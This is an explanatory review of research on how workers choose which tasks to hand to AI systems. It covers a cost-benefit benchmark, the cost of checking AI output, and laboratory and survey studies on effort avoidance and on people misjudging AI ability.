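# How workers misjudge which tasks to delegate to AI

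## What a good choice of task to hand over requires

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work have to decide which tasks to give it and which to do themselves. The AI is mostly a large language model, a system trained on text that can draft a letter, summarise a report or write code, and that can also work as an "agent", carrying out a long chain of steps alone. These systems do some tasks almost faultlessly and fail at others that look no harder, and workers often cannot tell which is which before trying. Psychologists, economists and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how well people choose. They worry in particular that workers hand over the tasks they dislike, when they would do better to hand over the ones AI does reliably.

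Many workers now choose which tasks to hand to AI. In March 2026, about 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (August 2026). The most common use was searching for information or technical help (37% of workers), followed by writing communications or instructions and generating ideas (32% each), interpreting, translating or summarising information (31%) and administrative tasks (27%). Many of these people use AI lightly. Among the 55%, only 24% had used it every day in the previous week (about 13% of all workers), and 30% had not used it at all that week. Gallup's tracking page *Artificial Intelligence* reports similar figures for August 2026, with 16% of employees using AI daily and 53% using it at least a few times a year.

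The Census Bureau also asked workers who had used AI in the last week how many more hours the work would have taken without it. They could only guess, because they had not done the same work without AI. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours and 30% said three or more. Another 10% said AI saved them no time, and 3% said it added time.

### The inputs to the decision

Delegation here means giving a task, or a separable part of one, to an AI system, whether or not the worker checks the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a transfer that also includes authority, responsibility and accountability. An employee who gives a task to a chatbot usually remains responsible for it and has to answer for errors such as a wrong figure in a report.

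Psychologists would class handing a task to AI as cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI, to reduce mental work. Reminders are the standard example. They can cut memory errors tenfold or more in experiments, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. But setting a reminder takes time and effort, and a person who set one for every routine errand could easily put in more than the reminders saved. People therefore have to choose which tasks to offload, even when the tool works.

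With AI, the choice depends on five quantities. One is the AI's reliability, the probability that it does a given task correctly. Reliability depends on the task as much as on the system, so a model's average score across many tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. Another is the worker's own accuracy on the same task, which matters just as much and is easier to forget. An AI that is right 90% of the time does better than a worker who is right 70% of the time but worse than one who is right 98% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that trust has to match the AI's real capabilities and also depends on knowing one's own. This match between what a person predicts and what then happens is called calibration.

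A good choice also depends on how the time and effort of doing the task by hand compare with those of handing it over. Handing it over involves writing the request, waiting for the output, and verification, which means checking the output and correcting its errors. Verification is often the largest part, and it varies enormously between tasks. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, while checking open-ended research requires a person to redo a fair amount of it.

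The last quantity is the stakes, meaning how much better a right result is than a wrong one. Tomašev and colleagues separate a task's criticality (how bad a failure would be) from its reversibility (whether anyone can undo it). A worker can fix an error in a draft email in seconds but can't undo sending the email to a client, so the same error can do much more harm once the email is sent.

### A simple benchmark

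Putting such quantities into a single rule is an old idea. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine for detecting faults by comparing expected values, given each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often faults occur. A version for everyday office tasks can be simpler. Delegate when

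V × (success rate with AI − own success rate) + (own cost − cost with AI) > 0

where V is the value of a right result over a wrong one, in the same units as the costs. Minutes or money would both do. The "success rate with AI" is the chance that the finished work is right after whatever checking the worker does, and the "cost with AI" includes that checking.

A hypothetical worker has three tasks, each with a V of 100. Doing any of them with AI takes effort worth 5, enough to make a request and quickly read the result, so the success rate with AI equals the AI's reliability.

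| Task | Own success rate | Success rate with AI | Own cost | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dull) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 20 | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| B (dull) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 20 | −25 + 15 = −10 |
| C (enjoyable) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 10 | 7 + 5 = 12 |

If she hands over A and B, the two tasks she dislikes, she gains 7 in total, less than the 17 she would gain by handing over A alone. If she hands over A and C, the two that the AI does reliably, she gains 29. Giving B to the AI is over-delegation, which means handing over a task that the worker should have kept, once quality, time and checking are counted. Keeping C is under-delegation, which means keeping a task that, by the same measure, she should have handed over. In this example, keeping C loses her 12, slightly more than the 10 she loses by handing over B, although it leaves no visible error.

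Delegating a task can be worthwhile even if the AI is less reliable than the worker. On task B, delegation saves 15 in cost, so it is worthwhile if the AI's reliability is above 0.80, even though the worker's own is 0.95. But high reliability is not enough by itself. If a two-line reply costs her 3 to write and the request to the AI costs 5, delegating it is not worthwhile, however well the AI writes it.

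B would also be a good task to hand over if the stakes were lower. The saving of 15 exactly offsets the extra errors at V = 60 and outweighs them below that. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this calculation into a general measure, the "break-even defect cost", which is the time a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors per task that it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. This seems the right way to handle stakes, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide shouldn't be given the same weight.

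### What checking does to the sum

More checking raises both the success rate and the cost. Suppose the worker checks the AI's version of task B thoroughly and catches and fixes four in five of its errors. The checking and repairs raise the cost with AI from 5 to 15. The success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.94 and the gain from delegating goes from −10 to +4, so whether B is worth delegating depends on how well she checks and repairs the AI's work.

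Skipping the check can look efficient when it only postpones work. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI to produce a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves another twenty-eight minutes but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to spend time correcting them.

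The same paper has a mathematical model of how much checking is worth doing. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 and missing it wastes ten hours, checking saves time whenever the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. With an AI that errs more than about one time in twelve, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task compared with a well-calibrated colleague, but loses 33.5 minutes once the time lost to missed errors is counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of workers.

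For real tasks, the best-known inputs come from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare AI versions with human ones. On a subset of 220 tasks, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average, by the professionals' own estimates, and assessing an AI's version took 109. Their formula for one attempt with AI adds the AI's own running time, the review time and, if the AI's version falls short, the full time to do the task by hand:

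expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − AI success rate) × own time

Since the AI needs only minutes, trying it saves time on average only if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time (109/404). GPT-4o, whose work beat the human version on 12.5% of tasks, would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast. Both models and their success rates are now long out of date, but review time depends on people, so there is less reason to expect it to have changed.

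One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in a business school professor's newsletter, offers a rule of thumb based on how long the task would take you, how likely the AI is to meet your standard, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate an output. If a task takes an hour by hand and the result takes half an hour to check, the AI has to succeed at least half the time for a single attempt to break even, and more often once you count the time spent on the request. For a ten-hour task, even several hours of working with the AI could be worthwhile.

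Both rules count only time and ignore the stakes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, for things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that the reviewer notices every failure.

The benchmark above treats each task as a one-off, so it leaves out deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, because an AI does the work that would have exercised it. This may happen to a worker who hands over the same kind of task every week. It would lower her own success rate later, and perhaps her ability to check the AI's work.

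### Mistake, preference and conflict of interest

The sum so far leaves out how much the worker dislikes A and B. Suppose she hates task B, and escaping it is worth 15 to her on top of the time and effort in the table. Handing it over then leaves her 5 better off (−10 + 15), but her employer, who pays for her time and bears the consequences of the result, is still 10 worse off. This is still over-delegation by the definition above, which counts quality, time and checking but not dislike, though it would be odd to say that she has misjudged anything.

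Three different things can lie behind the same bad-looking choice:

- It is a mistake if she has the facts wrong. If she believed that the AI was right on B 90% of the time, the benchmark would give her +10 when the truth is −10, and the correct figure would change her mind even if she didn't dislike the task at all.
- It is a preference if she has the facts right, would rather accept the errors than do the work, and bears the errors herself. A freelancer drawing up her own accounts is entitled to that trade.
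- It is a conflict of interest if she has the facts right and comes out ahead while somebody else bears the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show in a formal model that this can happen with no bias on the worker's part.

Better information helps when a worker mistakenly misjudges which tasks to delegate. It doesn't fix a conflict of interest, which requires changing who bears the consequences of errors. No remedy is needed when the choice is purely a matter of preference.

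Research on older kinds of automation had already partly drawn this distinction. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) traced the overuse and underuse of machines to three sources. Operators may fail to notice that they have a choice, misjudge the value of one of the options, or knowingly pick the one with the lower expected outcome. The paper classes all three as errors, but the last looks less like one given the operator's own reasons for avoiding the work.

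It can still be hard to tell a mistake from a preference. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain people's choices from their actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time. Most of these could apply at once to a worker with a new AI tool. If she hands over B for relief today and regrets it when the error surfaces next month, her choice is weak evidence of what she wanted.

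### Why dislike and reliability have to come apart

There are five explanations of how workers choose:

- Workers avoid effort: people tend to shun mental work when a less demanding option offers a similar reward, a tendency known as effort aversion, and so they hand over what they find tiring or dull.
- Workers have wrong beliefs about ability, whether the AI's or their own.
- Workers make wrong forecasts of savings, expecting AI to spare them more time or effort than it does.
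- Workers select sensibly, and their choices look strange only to an outsider who cannot see their costs and stakes.
- Workers respond to incentives that reward the wrong choice, because they keep the benefit of delegating and someone else gets the errors.

Wrong beliefs and wrong forecasts are both forecasting errors. A worker makes a forecasting error by wrongly predicting the AI's accuracy, their own accuracy, the time or effort saved, or their own later behaviour. For example, a worker may plan to check the output and then not do it.

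Task A can't distinguish between these five explanations. It is dull and the AI does it well, so a worker would hand it over under any of them. Most dull office tasks are plausibly also routine ones that AI handles well. If so, a record of workers handing over dull tasks fits all five explanations equally. Only tasks like B and C, where a worker's dislike of the task and the AI's reliability favor opposite choices, can show which of the two the worker follows.

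Even when a worker delegates B, the choice alone doesn't show why. She might hate the task, think the AI is right 90% of the time, think delegating saves her 27 when it saves 15, or have a manager who rewards speed and never looks at the result. Delegating B might also be the right choice. If a correct result is worth only 40, delegating gains 5, and the researcher was wrong to assume it was worth 100.

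Researchers face this problem whenever they infer beliefs from choices. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that the same observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and argues that researchers should ask people for their expectations directly, as probabilities. For delegation, researchers would ask workers, before they choose, how often they expect the AI to be right and how long they expect the task to take each way. They then need to measure the AI's actual accuracy and the actual times, and find out who bears the consequences of an error. A worker who expects the AI to be right 90% of the time on task B has a wrong belief. One who expects 70% and the true time saving, but still hands B over, may dislike the work or have little to lose from a wrong result, and questions about probabilities can't distinguish between those two reasons.

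## The view that people hand over what they find tiring or dull

The simplest explanation for why a worker gives a task to the AI is that she doesn't want to do it. She may hand it over even though she knows the AI gets it wrong three times in ten. This motive is hard to isolate at work because unpleasant tasks also tend to be slow, and saving time is a sensible reason to delegate. In the laboratory, psychologists can give two options the same reward and duration, so that they differ mainly in mental effort.

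### Choosing the easier of two tasks

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which says that if two actions bring the same reward, an animal gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. Nearly all the direct evidence concerned physical effort until *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) introduced an equivalent test for mental effort, the demand selection task.

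In their first experiment, 43 participants each drew 500 cards from two on-screen decks, choosing freely between the decks each time. Every card showed a number, and participants had to say whether it was below five if the card was blue, or whether it was even if the card was purple. In the easy deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time. In the hard deck it matched only 10% of the time, so participants who kept drawing from that deck had to keep switching rules. Nobody told them about this difference. They drew from the easy deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 preferred it.

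Kool and colleagues checked whether something other than effort could explain this preference. Participants couldn't have been trying to finish early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain it either, because the 14 people who made more errors on the easy deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easy one 71% of the time.

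The preference also appeared with other kinds of work. When 16 participants chose between subtraction problems that required carrying a digit and problems that didn't, they picked the easier kind 73% of the time, and none reliably preferred the harder kind. In another version, participants showed no preference in the first five minutes but a strong one by the third five-minute run, so they seem to have learned it from doing the work. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar figure of 65% from an online experiment with 811 people. People with higher IQ scores avoided the demanding option slightly more (r = 0.21), so the avoidance isn't limited to people who find the task difficult.

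The demand selection task has two limits as a model of delegation. First, people lose nothing by choosing the easy deck, so the experiments show only that they prefer less effort when the results are equal. The benchmark in the previous section already treats effort as a legitimate reason to delegate, and the experiments don't show that anyone accepts a worse result to avoid thinking. Second, the easy deck is more monotonous, so "tiring" and "dull" can't be treated as the same thing, and someone who wanted to escape tedium might well have preferred the hard deck.

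### How mental effort feels

People might avoid effort without disliking it, for instance to save energy for something else. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examines how effort feels. It combines 170 studies covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, from surgeons operating on patients to students sorting sounds. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire in which people rate how hard they had to work on a task and, separately, how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt.

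On a 100-point scale, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 extra points of negative feeling (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). David and colleagues tested whether this link varied with 15 features of the people and tasks, including education, work experience, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task. The only significant difference was that the link was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia. They concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive.

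Grund, Roelle and Schmid replied in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that this conclusion is premature, and there are reasons to be careful with it. The analysis compares the average ratings of different tasks, and people often do badly at tasks that take a lot of effort. Doing badly is discouraging in itself. David and colleagues adjusted for ten features of the tasks and participants, and the link stayed just as strong, but performance wasn't one of them. The questionnaire also has no question about enjoyment, so a surgeon could report being stressed by an operation that she found satisfying.

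Effort and unpleasantness can also differ within a single task. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment in which people rated both while doing a demanding memory task. The two ratings were strongly correlated, but effort tended to fall as the task went on while discomfort rose, which sounds a lot like boredom. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people were willing to do the task again. For delegation, this suggests asking workers how unpleasant a task is as well as how hard it is.

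### Giving up points for a reminder

An experiment can show that people over-delegate only if the easy option has a drawback. Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, and his colleagues built one into the optimal reminders task. The task involves no AI, but it is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of the benchmark in the previous section, because it measures how well each person does with and without reminders.

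Participants see numbered circles in a box and drag them to the bottom edge in order. Now and then a new circle appears in a colour that matches one of the other edges, then fades to yellow after two seconds. When its turn comes, the participant has to drag it to that edge instead. Participants can either remember the colour while moving the other circles or drag the new circle next to the correct edge as soon as it appears, so that its position reminds them where it goes. Several of these special circles appear in each round, so people who rely on memory forget many of them.

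A correct circle earns 10 points from memory but fewer with reminders, and the lower figure changes from round to round. The calculation then has four steps:

1. In some rounds the computer imposes one of the two methods, which gives the person's accuracy with memory and with reminders.
2. These two figures give the reminder value at which both methods would earn the same: break-even value = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders.
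3. In the other rounds the person chooses. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the choices gives the value at which they are equally likely to pick either method.
4. The break-even value minus this actual switching value is the "reminder bias". If it is above zero, the person uses reminders even when memory would earn more.

In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) describe a person who remembers 55% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders. She breaks even when reminders earn her 5.5 points per circle, so she should use her memory if they earn 5 and take the reminders if they earn 6. Because the calculation uses each person's own accuracy, the same number of reminders can be too many for someone with a good memory and too few for someone with a bad one.

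Many experiments have found that people choose too many reminders on average. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports an average bias of 0.52 points among 600 people. This is a small effect, and individuals differed widely. Other groups have had an average bias of 1.6 points, which is large when the break-even value is between 6 and 7.

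"Too many" here means more reminders than would earn the most points. A participant who dislikes holding colours in her head may be happy to give up a point or two to avoid it, which would be a preference rather than a mistake in the previous section's sense. But she might also choose reminders because she thinks her memory is worse than it is.

### Why low confidence is only part of the answer

People who are less confident in their memory set more reminders. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which this was true even though participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But the link is fairly weak. Among Boldt and colleagues' 600 participants, the correlation between confidence (relative to true accuracy) and the reminder bias was −0.2.

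*The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020) describes more telling evidence from an earlier experiment, in which Gilbert's group deliberately changed people's confidence. Some participants got hard practice rounds and discouraging feedback, which made them underconfident. Others got easy rounds and encouraging feedback, which made them overconfident. Both groups set too many reminders, but if low confidence were the whole cause, the overconfident group should have set too few.

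Engeler and Gilbert then tried correcting people's beliefs. They trained half of their 116 participants by asking them to predict their score before each practice round and then telling them their actual score. Untrained participants underestimated their unaided memory by about 15 percentage points. The trained group's average error was less than one percentage point, yet they still chose too many reminders. Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people were also avoiding the effort of remembering. They cite an experiment in which paying participants according to their points reduced the bias but didn't remove it, as one would expect if people were giving up points to avoid effort.

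Effort isn't the only possible explanation for the remainder, though. Reminders work almost every time, while relying on memory is a gamble, so a cautious person might choose reminders even if remembering took no effort. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, tested this by presenting the same choice in two ways. Participants gained points for each circle they got right in one version and lost points in the other. Every outcome was exactly 10 points lower in the losses version, so the best strategy was the same. People tend to avoid gambles over gains and accept them over losses. As expected, participants set too many reminders in the gains version and chose more optimally in the losses version. Remembering took the same effort in both, so effort can't explain the difference.

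The size of the reminder bias is weak evidence of how much people over-delegate to AI. Setting reminders is the safe option in that task, but using AI is often riskier than doing the work oneself, so cautious people would lean towards doing it themselves.

### What brief training changed

Since wrong beliefs explain part of the bias, more accurate beliefs should reduce it. Oddly, Engeler and Gilbert's training had not. Ngai and Gilbert tried again in 2026, in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, with just five practice rounds. Before each round, participants predicted what percentage of the special circles they would get right. Afterwards they saw their prediction, their score and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves.

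The table compares the two attempts. A person's bias can be positive or negative, so the average bias can be close to zero even if everyone chooses badly. The last column avoids this by ignoring the direction of each person's error.

| Experiment | Participants | Bonus for a high score | Average bias, untrained → trained | Average size of error, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engeler and Gilbert | 116 | No | 1.16 → 1.64 | Not given |
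| Ngai and Gilbert, experiment 1 | 164 | Yes | 1.60 → 0.81 | 2.30 → 1.91 |
| Ngai and Gilbert, experiment 2 | 416 (in four groups) | Yes | 0.79 → 1.13 | 2.42 → 1.99 |

In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, training halved the average bias. In the second, it didn't reduce the average bias, which they had said in advance they would test. The size of people's errors fell in both experiments. Training seems to have moved overconfident and underconfident people in opposite directions, each closer to their own best strategy. The improvement was useful but modest, and it only just reached statistical significance.

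In the second experiment, the training had a clear effect only when people heard their score after making predictions. Telling them explicitly that they had over- or underestimated themselves added nothing further.

Ngai and Gilbert offer several reasons why earlier training gave mixed results. Engeler and Gilbert paid a fixed fee, so participants could avoid the effort of remembering without losing money. Ngai and Gilbert gave a £1 bonus to everyone in the top half, which may have made points matter enough for accurate beliefs to affect choices. They also used a version of the task that they expected to measure the bias more precisely. Other researchers had given feedback only once, or had given invented feedback that participants may not have believed. The pay explanation seems plausible, but none of these experiments varied both pay and training to test it.

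A rough calculation from the averages in Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment fits this explanation. Before the main task, untrained participants expected to remember 47% of the circles. If they had been right, their break-even value would have been about 4.9 points, and they switched at about 5.1. Their choices were close to sensible given that belief, so effort avoidance would explain little. By the end they expected to remember 59%, which implies a break-even value of 6.0 and leaves a larger gap, so how much effort avoidance explains depends on which belief guided them. In Engeler and Gilbert's experiment, where points earned no money, trained participants had accurate beliefs on average and still gave up 1.64 points. People seem to indulge their dislike of effort mostly when they lose little by it. An employee whose manager never looks closely at the result similarly has little to lose.

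### Which emails people want AI to write

Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether the same motive guides the use of AI. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied this with emails in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They used GPT-5 to write 16 short scenarios in which a project manager has to answer a message, one for each combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to compose, from a more or less important sender, and routine or novel. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have AI draft the reply, making 750 comparisons in total.

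From these choices Lai and colleagues calculated a preference strength for each scenario, using a standard method called the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns strengths so that the chance of choosing scenario i over scenario j is as close as possible to

strength of i ÷ (strength of i + strength of j)

Across 16 email scenarios, the effort of composing the reply had a rank correlation of 0.597 with preference for AI help. The importance of the sender and how routine the email was each had a correlation of 0.244, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few scenarios. The correlation for urgency was about zero.

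When asked afterwards to rank the four features, however, participants put urgency first. In reflecting on their choices, 66% mentioned urgency, while 32% mentioned effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to recall, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. If so, surveys that ask workers why they use AI will understate how much they use it to avoid effort.

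Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, a tiny gap on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, participants who were comfortable with AI ranked effort very slightly ahead of urgency. Effort also wasn't a strong predictor of individual choices. A rule that gave effort most of the weight and ignored urgency predicted 61.3% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four features equally.

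A bigger problem is that a sensible worker would show the same pattern. Harder emails take longer to write, so handing them over saves more time whether or not the worker minds writing them. To separate dislike from time saved, researchers would need pairs of emails that take equally long to write but differ in how unpleasant they are. Even then, dislike might affect the choice indirectly, if people who dislike thinking also overestimate how much time AI will save them.

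The participants' reasons hint that they thought little about reliability. They wrote a short justification for every choice. Only 1.3% of the justifications mentioned that the AI's draft would be easy to check, and 4.8% mentioned keeping risky or sensitive emails away from AI. About 10% mentioned a template or earlier example to work from, often together with a belief that the AI would do well. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to read an AI's draft, correct it or send it to their boss. People may think harder about errors when they send the email under their own name.

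### Tasks that feel pointless

Email effort is mostly about what is tiring, while *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to dullness. It applies the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which the people doing them privately consider pointless, to single tasks. Workers rated how far they agreed with five statements about a task: that it feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, that it doesn't contribute to their organisation's goals, that they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and that they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances. Their answers correlated strongly enough to be combined into a single score.

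In total, 202 US workers gave 620 ratings of 171 mostly computer-based tasks from their own occupations. Tasks with high pointlessness scores tended to be routine and repetitive, such as processing loan applications, while those with low scores tended to involve judgement or other people, such as planning fundraising events. Workers also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do so completely. This question was adapted from the survey behind WORKBank, a database of what workers want AI to do. An increase of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point increase on this scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48).

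This is better evidence for the role of dislike than the email study. Workers are told to assume that the AI can do the whole task, which should remove most of their doubts about its ability. The statistical model also adjusts for the task and the occupation, so the result isn't simply that AI is better at the kinds of task people find pointless. Among workers who do the same task, those who see less point in it are keener to give it away. Still, people who are fed up with their jobs may rate everything as pointless and want AI to do all of it, which is hard to rule out with about three ratings per worker.

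Workers also thought that the AI would need less of their help with pointless tasks (−0.22 points per standard deviation). Ghia and colleagues take this as a sign that such tasks are suitable for AI, but they measured only what workers believed. Routine tasks may really need less supervision, and people who want to be rid of a task may also persuade themselves that it needs little care. If dislike affects beliefs in this way, asking workers how reliable they expect the AI to be won't fully separate the two explanations, because some of the dislike will show up as optimism about the AI.

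Preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents was among the tasks with a high score. A mistake in a contract can be very expensive, however pointless the paperwork feels to the person drafting it. Ghia and colleagues warn that such tasks may serve important purposes, such as compliance. Yet for the tasks workers found most pointless, they cared less about extreme precision and explanations from the AI, and more about speed and simplicity. Those priorities are a bad basis for choosing help with a contract, though they are fine for a form nobody reads.

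Neither Lai and colleagues nor Ghia and colleagues had an AI do any of the tasks, so they couldn't check whether it would have done them well. Applied to the earlier example, their results suggest that workers want to hand over both dull tasks, A and B. The results don't show whether workers would keep B after seeing how often the AI gets it wrong.

### When people want the effort

People tend to avoid effort, yet some of them sometimes enjoy it, for example when they play chess. Michael Inzlicht and colleagues named this the "effort paradox" in a 2018 review. David and colleagues summarise the evidence that effort can be enjoyable. Some people score high on "need for cognition", meaning they like thinking hard. Animals and people who have been rewarded for effort become more willing to make an effort on unrelated tasks. Many cultures also see hard work as a sign of good character.

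David and colleagues reply that people enjoy chess "despite the effort, not because of it", since its other pleasures outweigh the effort of thinking. This fits the results of Kool and colleagues, who varied the look and position of two options to cancel out arbitrary preferences and found nobody who strongly preferred the harder one. But their task, sorting coloured numbers, offers none of the pleasures of chess, so it isn't a good way to find people who enjoy a challenge.

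More recent experiments have less uniform results. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* adjusted the difficulty for each participant's skill. When the two difficulty levels were fairly close, participants were largely indifferent between them, and some preferred the harder one. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* distinguishes the effort a task requires from the effort a person chooses to give it. Required effort was associated with negative feelings, and freely given effort with positive ones.

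The paradox matters for delegation because a worker who enjoys task C may keep it even though the AI does it better, whereas one who simply minimised effort would hand it over. A version of this view based on dislike can therefore explain both under-delegation and over-delegation, while one based on effort alone can't. Ghia and colleagues' results fit the dislike version better. Planning a fundraising event takes a great deal of thought, but workers saw the most point in that kind of task and were least keen to give it away.

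## The view that people misjudge what the AI can do and what they can do

On this view, people try to give each task to whoever will do it better, but they choose badly because they misjudge the AI's accuracy or their own. A worker may give task B to the AI because she overrates the AI's accuracy on it, even if she doesn't mind doing it herself.

Nobody can test an AI on every task before using it, so people generalise from the few answers they have seen. This works fairly well with colleagues, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always do long division. It works less well with AI, as ChatGPT passed an exam from a business school course when it still miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

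### Expecting the AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI as if it were a person, a habit they call "human projection". Their model has two parts. First, people imagine that the AI has a single level of ability in a subject, which determines how well it does on every task in it. Second, they judge how hard a task is for the AI partly by how hard it is for people:

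perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). If people project, they should expect the AI to do worse on problems that humans find harder. They should also lower their estimate of its ability most when it fails an easy problem and raise it most when it solves a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average adult. It got about a fifth wrong, whether the problems were easy or hard for people.

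They then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems. The average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right. But people predicted about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, although ChatGPT's real success rate hardly changed. An accurate average is little help in choosing what to delegate if people misjudge how success varies across tasks.

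People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths. A separate group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and the most optimistic tenth of them gave predictions very similar to those about ChatGPT, both in level and in how steeply they fell with difficulty. The predictions of the group as a whole fell about twice as steeply as those about ChatGPT, which on its own might suggest that people project only some human difficulty onto AI.

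Participants also learned most from surprises, as the model predicts. Seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised their prediction for another problem by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. After a failure, the problem's difficulty made a difference of only about 5 points.

This mistake can easily look like effort aversion, because many dull office tasks are also easy for the person doing them. Task B is an example, which the worker gets right 95% of the time. If she assumes that it is easy for the AI too, she will hand it over even if she doesn't mind doing it.

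Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the mistake. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a maths problem to either the AI or a human, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each set. The best plan was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems.

About half the participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. At the end, 34% of them chose the AI for both sets and 55% chose the best plan. The others worked with the same AI presented as a neutral "black box", and 15% of them chose the AI for both sets and 73% chose the best plan. So a human-like presentation seems to make the mistake worse, though each group had fewer than 60 people and the difference in best plans was barely significant. Most people in both groups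 still learned the right split, whereas the theory predicts that people who project will eventually use the AI for everything or nothing.

### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study the same problem without assuming that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. They define a "human generalization function" as a person's belief that an AI will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, covering subjects from law and literature to arithmetic.

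For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, such as one about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic, seeing the answer to the first didn't change people's estimate for the second. When people did change their estimate, they did so fairly predictably. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted more revisions after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

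Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how users' generalisations can make a better AI less useful. One AI can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do well and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong. Consultants in a 2023 field experiment made a similar mistake when they used GPT-4 on a task outside its competence.

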